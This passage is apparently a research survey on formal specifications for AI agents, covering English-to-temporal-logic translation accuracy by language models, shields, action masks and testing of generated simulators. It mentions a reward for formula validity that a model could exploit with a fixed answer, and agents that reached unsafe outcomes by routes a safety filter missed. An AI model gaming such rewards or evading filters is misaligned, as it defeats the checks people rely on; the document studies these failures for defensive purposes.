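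A refinement can satisfy the implication but be useless, since an impossible specification satisfies it vacuously. AutoSpec therefore also trains the agent on each change to see whether success improves. A higher success rate can still mislead. Restricting the starting region raised success from 40% to 80%, but if the task can begin anywhere in the old region, the 80% figure leaves out the hardest starts.

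AutoSpec bases its changes on recorded runs, and most of these changes require some successful runs. One learning algorithm spread its exploration over the whole graph and had no successful runs on some edges, so AutoSpec could not refine those edges.

AutoSpec also cannot repair a specification that is too strict. Removing J from the car's draft would violate AutoSpec's rule, because the new draft would accept runs that the old one rejected. Any program that rewrites specifications, including a language model, could treat narrowing and widening differently. If the original goal or safety rule is right, a narrower version cannot permit anything wrong, and a solver can often check that it is narrower. A wider version needs separate evidence, such as a reward from the environment or a person's approval. For an efficiency mask, by contrast, removing actions is the change that needs evidence.

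### Masks that hide their own errors

LARL-RM could learn that J was unnecessary because its draft never stopped the car from taking another road. Suppose someone had also turned the draft into a hard mask that blocks every turn towards b until the car has been to J. Say the direct route takes 4 steps and the route through J takes 8.

| Use of the draft | Rewarded runs the program can see | What happens to the error |
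|---|---|---|
| Limits the inferred reward machine only | Through J and direct | A direct run exposes it |
| Also serves as a hard mask | Only through J | It stays |
| Also serves as a mask that loosens | Through J, later perhaps direct | A direct run can expose it |

With the hard mask, the draft accepts every rewarded run, and the learned reward machine predicts every reward correctly. The car takes twice as long as necessary to reach b, but the success rate doesn't show this because the car can reach b in every episode. If roadworks later close J, the car can't reach b.

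More training does not help, because the lemma of Xu and colleagues guarantees a minimum probability only for available actions, and the mask reduces a blocked action's probability to zero. LARL-RM would still converge, but to the best policy under the mask. A solver with a symbolic model of the environment could find the direct route.

A mask that blocks every route is easier to notice because the success rate stays at zero. SCALAR would then send failed runs to GPT-5. But its records list only the actions the agent took, so GPT-5 would also need to see the mask to identify the cause.

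Zabounidis and colleagues suggest using skill specifications as action masks in future work, to remove actions that a skill never requires. In their experiment with the two-iron pickaxe, this could have prevented the correction. The specification required only one piece of iron, so a mask for making the pickaxe might have removed mining, as SGRL's mask for the stone pickaxe does. The agent could then never have picked up the second piece, and GPT-5 would have had no lucky success to learn from.

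Even without a mask, the agent's runs provide less varied evidence as it improves. Parac and colleagues note that an agent following a learned reward machine mostly produces runs close to the best path it knows. Their program treats rare sequences as possible noise, so it could discard valid alternatives. To prevent this, it generates extra examples from the current machine, which preserve the routes already in the machine but can't add missing ones.

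A better way to find missing routes is to run some episodes without the mask, ideally before the agent has settled on one route. If the simulator can save its state, as SCALAR's can, the program could also return to an earlier state, take a blocked action and let the agent continue without the mask. Each run would have to last a while, because the benefit of a turn or a piece of iron may only appear many steps later. If the mask is there for safety, these trials have to stay in the simulator, so they can't find actions that are wrongly blocked only because the simulator differs from the real environment.

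## From English requirements to temporal logic: how often the formula means something else

LARL-RM could correct its drafts because they conflicted with the agent's rewards. A safety rule usually starts as an English sentence, and the environment may give no signal when the agent breaks it. Without that signal, the translation into logic has to be right from the start.

### One sentence, six formulas

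One example is the requirement "after the alarm, stay out of the room until it is cleared". In the formulas below, "alarm" is true at the step when the alarm goes off, "room" is true whenever the agent is in the room, and "clear" is true at the step when someone gives the all-clear. The formulas use one more operator, W ("weak until"), which works like U but doesn't require the awaited event to happen.

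| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong until | G(alarm → (¬room U clear)) | After every alarm, stay out until the all-clear, which must come |
| Weak until | G(alarm → (¬room W clear)) | The same, but the all-clear may never come |
| One step to leave | G(alarm → X(¬room W clear)) | The ban starts one step after the alarm |
| Moved bracket | G((alarm → ¬room) W clear) | Stay out only at the step when the alarm goes off |
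| First step only | alarm → (¬room W clear) | The ban applies only to an alarm at the very first step |
| No return | G(alarm → G ¬room) | After an alarm, never enter again |

Four short runs show how much these differ. The alarm goes off at the second step in the run where the agent enters too early, and at the first step in the other three.

| Formula | Agent waits for the all-clear, then enters | No all-clear comes, agent stays out | Agent enters before the all-clear | Agent is inside at the alarm and leaves at once |
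|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong until | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Weak until | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One step to leave | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Moved bracket | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| First step only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No return | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Each of the six formulas allows at least one of these runs and forbids at least one, so all six are satisfiable and non-trivial. A solver that checks only these two properties would accept them all.

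The speaker probably means the version that gives the agent one step to leave. Under the weak-until formula, an agent that is inside when the alarm goes off breaks the rule before it can leave. The strong-until formula requires an all-clear that the agent cannot bring about. A strong "until" makes more sense when the agent controls the event, though the English word is the same in both cases. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a robot that must stay out of a parking lot until it reaches a certain house, which it can drive to itself.

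### From a sentence to a controller

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a system that goes all the way from an English sentence to a controller for a simple two-wheeled vehicle:

1. A language model translates the sentence into LTL.
2. A program turns the formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user confirms that this is what they meant.
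3. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, converts the formula into an automaton.
4. The program combines the automaton with a simplified, finite description of the vehicle and computes a controller, along with the starting states from which it is sure to satisfy the formula.

The test of the translation step started with random formulas generated by Spot. Removing contradictions, trivial formulas and duplicates left 897, and adding 578 rewritten versions with the same meaning brought the total to 1,475. Fixed rules turned each formula into stiff English, and three language models each paraphrased the result, giving 5,900 pairs of a sentence and a formula in all.

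A translation counts as correct if it is equivalent to the original formula, meaning that exactly the same runs satisfy both. A tool called Spot checks this by searching for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. Differences in notation don't matter, so "¬F room" and "G ¬room" count as the same.

| Model | Correct without examples in the prompt | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
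| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Accuracy fell as formulas grew. Bayat and colleagues define a formula's size as its number of operators and symbols, and its temporal depth as the number of temporal operators nested inside one another. The weak-until formula for the alarm has size 7 and depth 2, while the benchmark goes up to size 80 and depth 9.

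With the other measures held fixed, the size of the formula's automaton was the strongest predictor of whether a translation was correct. An increase of one standard deviation in automaton size multiplied the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44, compared with 0.65 for formula size and 0.77 for temporal depth. For a model that gets two thirds of its translations right, that increase would lower the share to just under half. The length of the English sentence mattered little, so short sentences are not necessarily safe to translate.

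Some of the errors came from the English paraphrases. Human reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 10 percentage points. They reviewed only sentences that all five models had got wrong, so the review could raise scores but hardly lower them. The requirements also come from random formulas, so they are unlike most that people write. An engineer can therefore use the scores to rank the models and see the effect of complexity, but not to predict how many of their own rules a model would get right.

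Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was only 48.4% when Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholder symbols with coloured regions on a map, because the model then had to connect ordinary words to symbols as well as get the logic right. Their software found a controller for 97.3% of the correct translations it could handle, and every one of these controllers satisfied its formula. They did not test wrong translations, but the software would have produced controllers that satisfied wrong formulas just as reliably.

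### Well formed, satisfiable and wrong

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) measured how many errors get past automatic checks. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on about 180,000 requirements from thirteen fields, such as aerospace and medical devices. The model writes a stylised English in which each keyword stands for one operator, for example "always, if alarm, then not room weakly until clear". A parser converts this into LTL, and Spot checks that the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial. If either rejects the output, a repair program tries small changes, such as adding a missing bracket.

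On new requirements, 93.7% of the outputs were well formed and 86.2% also passed both of Spot's checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. Dividing 27.8 by 86.2 gives 32%, so about two thirds of the formulas that passed every automatic check were wrong. (Another breakdown in the paper implies that about 80% passed, but even then 65% of them were wrong.)

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of these undetected errors by hand. In 41, the operators had the wrong scope, as in the formula with the moved bracket. Another 28 confused similar operators such as U and W, and 17 contained wrong, missing or invented symbols. The repair program made more formulas pass, but only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were correct, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair.

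They also trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding formulas that parse and pass Spot's checks and penalizing repairs. This reward does not depend on the requirement, so a model that answered "always, not room" to everything would get the maximum reward. Even so, the training raised the share of correct formulas from 18.2% to 27.8%. Fewer rejected formulas can explain only part of the gain, because the share of correct formulas among those that passed also rose, from about 25% to 32%. The model had already learned from worked examples, which probably kept it from exploiting the reward, but longer training might still lead it to do so.

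Models can now be designed to produce only well-formed formulas. Schön and colleagues' 421-million-parameter classifier constructs a formula from the outside in, choosing an operator or symbol for each open position. For a rule like the one about the parking lot, it chooses "always", then "if-then", then the condition and "until", and so on. Every combination of choices gives a valid formula, so validity is no evidence that the choices were right, and a wrong outer choice makes everything inside it wrong.

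A faster version answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never go. On one benchmark, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model in the comparison. But it can only produce patterns that its questions cover. If it had only "visit" and "avoid", the closest it could get to the alarm rule would be "never enter the room".

### Why the scores cannot be compared

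Quansah and Bonnah tested general-purpose models from 2024, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 15.4% right. Newer models are surely better, but comparing this score with the 69% of Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't show by how much, because the two tests are too different.

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, show how far a score can move even when the model and the sentences stay the same. Their system helps small open models with similar examples from a library, a filter that blocks ungrammatical output, and error messages from a parser. With the model Qwen2.5-14B, it translated up to 78.6% of 70 common requirements correctly. On 36 harder sentences from an earlier benchmark, the result depended on the library and the marking:

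| Library examples that resemble test sentences | Only the expert's reading counts | Other plausible readings count too |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Removed | 50.0% | 63.9% |

One of the 36 sentences is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually". The expert took the condition to mean that a and b are not both true, but it could also mean that both are false. The model gave the expert's answer when the library contained a similar sentence translated the expert's way, and the other reading when it didn't. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored in the library, the model's answer changed too. A good score on this sentence therefore depends on knowing how the expert reads such conditions. An advantage of the method is that engineers could use it to teach a model their own readings.

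Benchmarks also give different formulas for nearly identical sentences. Andresel and colleagues expect G(p → G q) for "After p, always q". Bayat and colleagues' prompt gives p → G q for a sentence that says q must always hold from the point where p holds. The second formula applies only if p is true at the first step, so the same answer could be marked correct on one test and wrong on the other.

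Measured accuracy also depends on how the formulas are marked. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) found that requiring an exact match with the reference formula understates quality, especially for vague requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements five times each. They judged the 450 formulas by hand, because a real requirement can have several correct translations, and also measured how often the five answers agreed. Agreement is easy to compute for a new requirement, but a model that makes the same mistake five times gets a perfect agreement score.

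Comparisons within one test are safer, and in the tests by Andresel and colleagues, translations sometimes became less accurate even as their syntax improved. Qwen2.5-14B on its own produced formulas that were well formed 95.7% of the time and correct 68.5% of the time. With the LTL grammar in the prompt and the filter on, 97.1% were well formed but only 50.0% were correct. For the smaller Phi-3-Mini, adding the grammar to the prompt of an otherwise identical system raised the well-formed share from 91.4% to 92.8% but cut the correct share from 64.2% to 35.7%.

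### Checking against a stated safety rule

Equivalence is the right test for a benchmark, but it needs a correct formula to compare with, and anyone who has one does not need the translation. For a new task, there may at least be a safety rule that an expert has already written in logic. A program can then check language inclusion:

$$L(\varphi) \subseteq L(\psi)$$

L(φ) is the set of runs that satisfy the new formula φ, and L(ψ) is the set that satisfy the safety rule ψ. If L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ), every run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ. AutoSpec used the same relation when it narrowed a specification.

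Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, used this check on 50 driving instructions:

1. GPT-4 translates the instruction into a formula.
2. GPT-4 replaces the formula's symbols with similar ones from the safety rule, so "go_straight_500m" becomes "straight_500m".
3. A program searches for a run that the formula allows and the rule forbids.
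4. If it finds one, GPT-4 explains the problem and rewrites the formula, and the check starts again, for up to 25 rounds.

Before this loop, 98% of the formulas violated the safety rule. Li and colleagues report a violation rate of 0% afterwards, which is guaranteed because the program outputs a formula only if it passes the check. The program produced a formula for 36 of the 50 instructions. By a separate measure, 88% of the outputs were consistent with the original instruction, and some of the differences were deliberate changes for safety.

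The result also depends on the one safety rule in the experiment, which is printed as

$$G\big((s \lor r) \to (r \to s \to l)\big) \to G(k \land d)$$

where s stands for driving straight for 500 metres, r for a right turn, l for a left turn, k for driving straight for 1 kilometre and d for arriving at the destination. A car that stays parked breaks this rule, because the condition before the last arrow is true and the conclusion is false. A car can satisfy the rule by turning right and driving 500 metres straight in the same step without turning left, which makes the condition false. The printed formula may contain a mistake, but as it stands, complying with it has little to do with safe driving.

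Inclusion does not test whether the formula describes the task, either. In Li and colleagues' main example, the car should drive 200 metres, turn right onto Maple Street and continue to its destination. The first formula requires the car to drive 200 metres but not to turn right; it only constrains what happens if the car does turn. A car that drives 200 metres and parks therefore satisfies it. The revisions left the part about Maple Street unchanged. As with AutoSpec, a contradictory formula would pass vacuously.

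Requirements can serve as a check on one another. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model mistranslated the second as "there are never any requests", and the solver reported a conflict with the third. Without the third requirement, the error would have gone unnoticed. With other wordings, the model translated each requirement correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and", so an ordinary program should do the joining.

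### Asking the user

Only the person who wrote the requirement can settle what it means, but they may not be able to read LTL. One solution is to translate the formula back into English. Bayat and colleagues' system does this with fixed rules, so the translation cannot hide an error by correcting it, as a language model might. But the English can be as ambiguous as the original. The rules translate "¬room U clear" into a phrase with "until", so the strong-until formula for the alarm reads just like the requirement. A user would probably approve it without noticing that it requires the all-clear to be given eventually. Bayat and colleagues leave measuring the effect of this confirmation step on the controllers to future work.

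*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates the comparison by having a judge model score the back-translation against the original, and it withholds formulas that score too low. In one example, it withheld a formula whose back-translation scored 40 out of 100 for its time limits. This catches plain mismatches, but the judge model has the same trouble with "until" as a person does.

Concrete runs are less ambiguous. In the *NeuroSTAR* (2026) test, three people judge whether one of the shortest runs that violate the formula also violates the English sentence. For the strong-until formula, such a run could contain only an alarm. The raters would say that this doesn't break the rule, which exposes the error. But the test finds only formulas that forbid too much. With the moved bracket, the shortest violation has the agent in the room when the alarm goes off, and the raters may well agree that this is wrong.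 To find that error, they would have to see a run that the formula allows, in which the agent walks in one step after the alarm. *NeuroSTAR* suggests adding allowed runs to future tests.

If there are several candidate formulas, it is best to ask the user about runs on which they disagree, which an equivalence check produces automatically. Andresel and colleagues describe an earlier tool, LLMon, that works this way. For the alarm, it could be enough to ask whether an agent that is inside when the alarm goes off may leave at once without breaking the rule. If the user says yes, only the formula that gives the agent one step to leave remains. The method fails if the right formula is not among the candidates.

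Users can also correct a formula piece by piece. On the 36 hard sentences, the accuracy of nl2spec, an earlier tool, rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when users corrected the translations of individual phrases, a large gain for an old model. But *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that these users have to reason about formal structure, which the translation was supposed to spare them.

### A shield enforces the formula it was given

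A shield built from the formula with the moved bracket would let a robot walk into the room one step after the alarm. A monitor using the same formula would not log this as a violation.

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four-legged robots that take commands in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated each command into a gait, speed and posture, and a shield replaced any action that broke rules such as "never gallop on a steep slope". Over 480 runs of 1,000 steps, there were 495 violations without the shield and none with it. The shield added about 0.1 milliseconds per step. Because the model could not bypass the shield, this is strong evidence that a shield can contain a language model's mistakes. But the experiment counted violations of the same rules that the shield enforces, and the language models had no access to those rules, so it does not show what happens when a model writes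 them.

The simulation also satisfied the shield's assumptions. One of Rodríguez and Sánchez's example assumptions is that the slope changes by at most 2 units per step, and they programmed the simulated slope to stay within that limit, which a real hillside might exceed.

Even a correct rule may not ensure safe results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that use software tools. A filter stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a safety rule, because they found unsafe routes the filter did not block. This is a single study, but it suggests that rules about individual actions can miss what the user wanted from the task as a whole.

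### When the assumptions fail

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the environment violates a shield's assumptions. An engineer or other expert writes the specifications, so a language model did not cause the failures. GR(1) is a restricted form of LTL in which every specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees". This restriction makes shields much faster to compute.

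In their Minepump example, a controller pumps water out of a mine but must not run the pump near methane, which could explode:

| Role | Formula |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | G(highwater → X pump) |
| Guarantee | G(methane → X ¬pump) |
| Assumption | G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater) |
| Assumption | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) |

The operator Y means "at the previous step", so the third formula assumes that two steps of pumping clear the high water. The last formula assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one guarantee requires the pump to be on at the next step and the other requires it to be off. No action satisfies both, and the shield's proof no longer applies.

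Georgescu and colleagues' system repairs the specification while the agent is running:

1. A monitor detects that the environment has broken an assumption and pauses the agent.
2. A logic-learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
3. A solver checks whether the system can still keep its guarantees. If it can't, the program weakens the guarantees too.
4. The solver builds a new shield, and the agent continues.

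In Minepump, the repaired guarantee requires pumping only when there is no methane. The other test was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The original specification assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step under water, but in the test it fell twice as fast below a certain level. The table shows how often reinforcement-learning agents met the guarantees:

| Shield | Minepump, assumptions hold | Minepump, assumption broken | Seaquest, assumptions hold | Seaquest, assumption broken |
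|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Repaired during use | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each fixed shield went from perfect to useless because of one wrong assumption. The assumptions held during training, so the shields' performance there gave no sign of the problem.

Georgescu and colleagues measure success after repair against the repaired guarantees, which are weaker than the original ones, so a perfect score does not mean that the agent meets the original guarantees. In Minepump, the repair allows a risk of flooding to avoid an explosion. That is probably the right choice, but an engineer may want to make it personally. In Seaquest, the repair keeps the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen and drops some of the requirements to reach divers.

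Some assumptions also serve only to make the proof possible. Georgescu and colleagues wanted to guarantee that high water always clears eventually, but methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. They therefore assumed that, again and again, methane is absent for two steps in a row. The solver showed that some such assumption was necessary, but checking whether theirs is true would require measurements in the mine.

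This kind of repair starts only when the environment breaks an assumption. With the moved-bracket formula, the robot can enter the room too early even when the environment satisfies every assumption, so the monitor would detect nothing and the wrong formula would stay in force.

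## Tests on sampled runs: how rare rules escape them

Running a generated program and looking at the results requires neither a reference formula nor a symbolic model of the environment. This may expose a wrong formula, such as the one with the moved bracket, but only if at least one sampled run reaches a situation where the error matters.

### Code as Reward: two expert runs and a hundred random ones

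Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, built such a test into VLM-CaR, the system that Potteiger and colleagues later imitated with their Procedure variant. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 sees one image of the starting state and one of the goal, infers the task and splits it into subtasks.
2. For each subtask, it writes scripts that find the relevant objects by colour and shape, and a script that returns "true" when the subtask is complete.
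3. The scripts run on 2 expert runs and 100 random runs. A subtask passes if it is completed in both expert runs and in fewer than 10% of the random ones.
4. If a subtask fails, GPT-4 has to refine its script.
5. A person assembles the accepted scripts into a reward function, and the agent trains with it.

GPT-4 made up to 11 failed attempts before a script was accepted. For the key in MiniGrid, its first script checked whether the agent was near the key, which was true in 43% of the random runs. The accepted script checks whether the key has disappeared from the image.

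With the generated rewards, PPO agents solved the 8 by 8 Door Key task within a million steps, while agents with only the task's own reward did not. The rewards also generally helped a simulated robot arm push and slide a block. In three other robot tasks, Venuto and colleagues used the generated rewards to score four existing policies of different skill, without training any agents. The rewards clearly separated all four policies in one task, but in the other two the best policies scored about the same.

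Venuto and colleagues also describe an error that their test would miss. Suppose the robot has to put several red blocks into bowls, and the script checks only one of them. An expert puts that block into a bowl along with the others, and a random policy rarely does, so the script passes the test. But it would reward an agent that moved one block and stopped. They suggest also requiring the script to report success only near the end of an expert run, when all the blocks are in place.

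### What a clean record proves

If a program fails in a share p of all runs, it passes n independent runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten runs without a failure, the number proposed for the behaviour-tree formulas, are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. For two runs the limit is 78%, and for a hundred it is 3%. These limits also assume that nobody revised the program until it passed those same runs. If eleven versions have been rejected, the twelfth may pass because it happens to suit those runs, even if it is wrong.

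The same formula gives the chance of missing a rare rule. If a rule matters in one step out of 1,000 on average, a test of 1,000 independent steps has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 steps.

However, steps from the same run are not independent, which usually makes a rare rule even easier to miss. Suppose the rule applies only in one room, one run in 100 enters that room, and such a run spends 10 of its 100 steps there. The rule still applies at one step in 1,000 on average. But ten runs, which again supply 1,000 steps, all miss the room with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Once a run has entered the room, its further steps there add little new information.

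Runs of the same policy also repeat much of the same behavior. If an expert always takes the same route through a fixed layout, ten recordings contain no more information than one. If the policy never enters the room where a rule applies, no number of runs will expose an error in that rule.

### The omitted-rule law

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026) measures how much harm such a miss does. Its generated programs are simulators that predict the next state from the current state and an action. A planner tries out action sequences in the simulator, takes the first action of the best one and plans again. A simulator passes the test if it reproduces every step of N random runs to within a small tolerance.

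The law gives the expected harm from a simulator that leaves out a rule:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N$$

Here r is the probability that a random run triggers the rule at least once, so $(1-r)^N$ is the probability that the whole test misses it. The play cost compares average returns in the real environment:

$$\text{play cost} = \frac{J_{\text{truth}} - J_{\text{model}}}{J_{\text{truth}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

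The three returns are those of a planner with the true simulator, a planner with the faulty one and a policy that acts at random. A play cost of 0 means the fault did no harm, and 1 means the planner with the faulty simulator did no better than the random policy.

The law assumes that the runs are independent, that the simulator is correct wherever the omitted rule does not apply, and that the loss in play is uncorrelated with passing the test. The last assumption always holds for a single fixed program. Under these assumptions, the factor $(1-r)^N$ is exact, but the loss in play has to be measured. If the runs depend on one another, the chance of a miss is the product of the terms $1-r_i$, where $r_i$ is the probability that run $i$ triggers the rule given that no earlier run did. The average rate is not enough to calculate this product.

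### A cart that does not know about the wall

In the simplest environment, a cart moves along a line with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind a wall that the cart can't pass. A planner with the true simulator goes left and earns 17.77. If the simulator leaves out the wall, the planner drives right, hits it and keeps pushing against it until the episode ends. This happened in every test episode, for every position of the wall.

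The farther away the wall is, the less often a random run touches it:

| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Play cost | Danger, 20 runs | Danger, 40 runs | Danger, 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Aguilar Martín then checked the predicted miss rate by running 300 tests of 40 runs each. With the wall at position 8, the simulator without a wall passed 66.7% of the tests, close to the 66.2% the law predicted. Measured and predicted rates also agreed closely for a pendulum with a hard stop and a plane with two sticky patches.

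A stricter tolerance does not help, because the simulator's predictions are exact until the cart reaches the wall. The test was also a poor guide to which errors matter. It always rejected a simulator with twice the true drag, although that error did not hurt the planner's performance, and it passed the simulator without the wall two times out of three.

The harm also depends on the planner. A different planning method, whose search seldom reached beyond the wall, lost almost nothing. That method still isn't safe, because a search that seldom looks that far ahead can also miss real rewards. All three environments were built to show the effect, so we can't infer from the results how common such rules are elsewhere.

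### When a language model writes the simulator

Aguilar Martín next gave two sizes of GPT-5.4 a description that left out the wall, along with 40 random runs, and had them write simulators. The same runs served as the test. In 20 separate samples, no run touched the wall. All 20 resulting programs passed the test, but none contained a wall, and the planner got stuck with every one. No learner could have done better from those samples alone, because they would look the same with or without a wall.

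When the sample did contain a contact, the models' success depended on the shape of the rule. They wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts for the wall and the pendulum's stop, but in none of 156 attempts for regions in the plane, where they often wrote a straight boundary instead of a circle. GPT-5.4 inferred the radius correctly in all 20 attempts when it was given the circle's centre. It failed in all 20 when told only that the region was a circle, although a simple least-squares fit found the circle in 12 of the same samples.

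New test runs catch some of the errors that the original runs missed. Of 650 programs that were perfect on their own sample, 40 failed when tested on 40 new runs, almost all of them only where the omitted rule applied. With the wall at position 8, the predicted chance that a simulator without a wall passes the tests falls from 63% to 40% with the extra runs.

Fresh runs are less effective against invented rules. Four of the pendulum programs contained the correct stop and a second stop that the true simulator does not have. Forty new runs caught only one of the four, and another hundred did not expose the other three. Comparing each program with the true simulator on a dense grid of states and actions exposed all four. A mask based on such a program could wrongly block an action, because the program treats a reachable position as unreachable.

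### A chess rule that random games rarely need

A rule that rarely matters in random play can matter often in skilled play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), the companion study from July, uses a chess variant on a 5 by 5 board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general or, if both generals are still alive after 100 turns, by having more pieces. The piece count decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners.

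The rule never comes up in 36% of samples of forty random games, so a simulator without it can pass with 100% accuracy. Such a simulator also agreed with the true rules on at least 98% of the states the planner visited. But the planner that used it scored 0.404 against an opponent with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win, because the few states the simulator got wrong were the ones that decided games. When both planners had the true rules, the score was 0.495.

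The smaller GPT-5.4 model then wrote 20 simulators from a description without the rule. Nine passed, and all nine lost more often than the true simulator did, by 0.154 on average. Ten others were tested on samples that contained a game decided by the rule, and none of them passed. The model did not add the rule even after 54 examples of it and 12 rounds of revision. With the complete rules in the description, all 20 simulators passed and played almost as well as the true one.

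### A proof inherits the gaps

Potteiger and colleagues wrote their symbolic environment model by hand. A language model could write one too, but in the variant of LockedRoom with a second key, for example, it might omit the rule that an agent can carry only one object. A solver could then prove that a mask forbidding "drop" always leaves a way to finish, although in the real grid an agent holding the wrong key would be stuck.

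Aguilar Martín points out that a safety filter built on an accepted simulator has the same blind spot as the simulator, which an independently specified shield avoids. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has trained in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the shortcut is used by forklifts, which the robot has never encountered. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified.

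Delgrange also proposes letting a language model write environment programs and revise them when a model checker finds a counterexample. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent and that errors may grow as the specification drifts. Because a counterexample shows only that the program violates the specification, not that it differs from the warehouse, the robot still needs new observations to discover the forklifts.

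Testing a mask directly on random runs has the same weakness. Such a test tries each blocked action in the states that random runs visit, to see whether it would have been useful. A random agent rarely reaches the locked door with the key in hand, so the test will probably miss a mask that wrongly blocks "toggle" there, even though a competent agent needs that action in every run.

### Aiming the tests

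Some of the test runs should therefore come from a competent policy. Aguilar Martín tried this on a small game called Beacon, where two players each have a hidden type that determines which moves are safe. A wrong move loses the game immediately. After surviving eight moves each, the players must guess each other's type, which the earlier moves reveal. The faulty program, written by hand for this test, infers the type correctly until the final round and then reverses it.

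One random game in 65,536 reaches the final round. The program passed a test of 2,000 random games, with no errors in 8,156 checks, and then lost all 1,200 games it played. When a competent planner played one of the 2,000 games instead, the test found four errors and rejected the program. The planner must use the true rules, because one that relies on the faulty program might avoid the situations where the program is wrong. The improvement is also limited to situations that this planner reaches.

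Software testers have other ways of steering tests towards rare cases, such as favouring runs that travel far or execute new branches of the program. Aguilar Martín mentions these methods but did not test them on simulators. Favouring new branches could help find an invented stop, but it is less promising for an omitted rule, which has no branch in the program.

### Searching for counterexamples

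A search can look for disagreements systematically instead of relying on random runs to reach one. In Beacon, a search that always expanded the deepest state found the error after 17 states. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every wrong move ends the game, leaving only one path to follow. In other games the number of paths can grow exponentially, and a search that stops early has the same limitation as Z3's check of 25-state runs.

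In small environments, the search can cover every state. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect a planner. This comparison requires an executable version of the true rules, which is available for a simulated environment but not for a warehouse.

### Comparing independent versions

Another idea is to have several models write the simulator or the mask and to examine every disagreement. None of these studies tested it, but the cart experiment suggests a limit. Both sizes of GPT-5.4 worked from the same ten samples, none of which included a wall contact, and both left out the wall every time, so a comparison would have found no disagreement about it. In small trials, models from two other families also left out rules that their samples did not show. Versions written from the same description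 and sample are likely to miss the same rules, even if different models write them. A comparison might work better for invented rules, since two models may not invent the same one.

Giving each version different information would probably help more, for example the official documentation for one and recorded runs for the other. This is also untested.

### Correcting the simulator's user

No test will catch every error, so Aguilar Martín also changed the planner to record where a prediction failed and reject plans that pass through that place. In the cart and pendulum environments, the planner avoided an obstacle after hitting it once. The change worked less well around the circular patches, and the planner still got stuck in 7 of 20 episodes when the patches were farthest away. The planner also has to hit an obstacle before it can learn to avoid it, which is acceptable for a cart that bumps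 into a wall but not for a robot that could hit a forklift.

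## MetaAct: generated action rules replayed on old runs before use

Anyone with an agent already in use has logs of its successes and failures, and can test a new rule on them without running the agent again. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind CAMEL) built a system around this test. Their agents are language models that act by writing text commands, and the system uses no reinforcement learning. The rules still work as hard masks, because a program blocks any command that breaks one. Zhao and colleagues also measured how well the test on old runs predicts the harm a rule will do.

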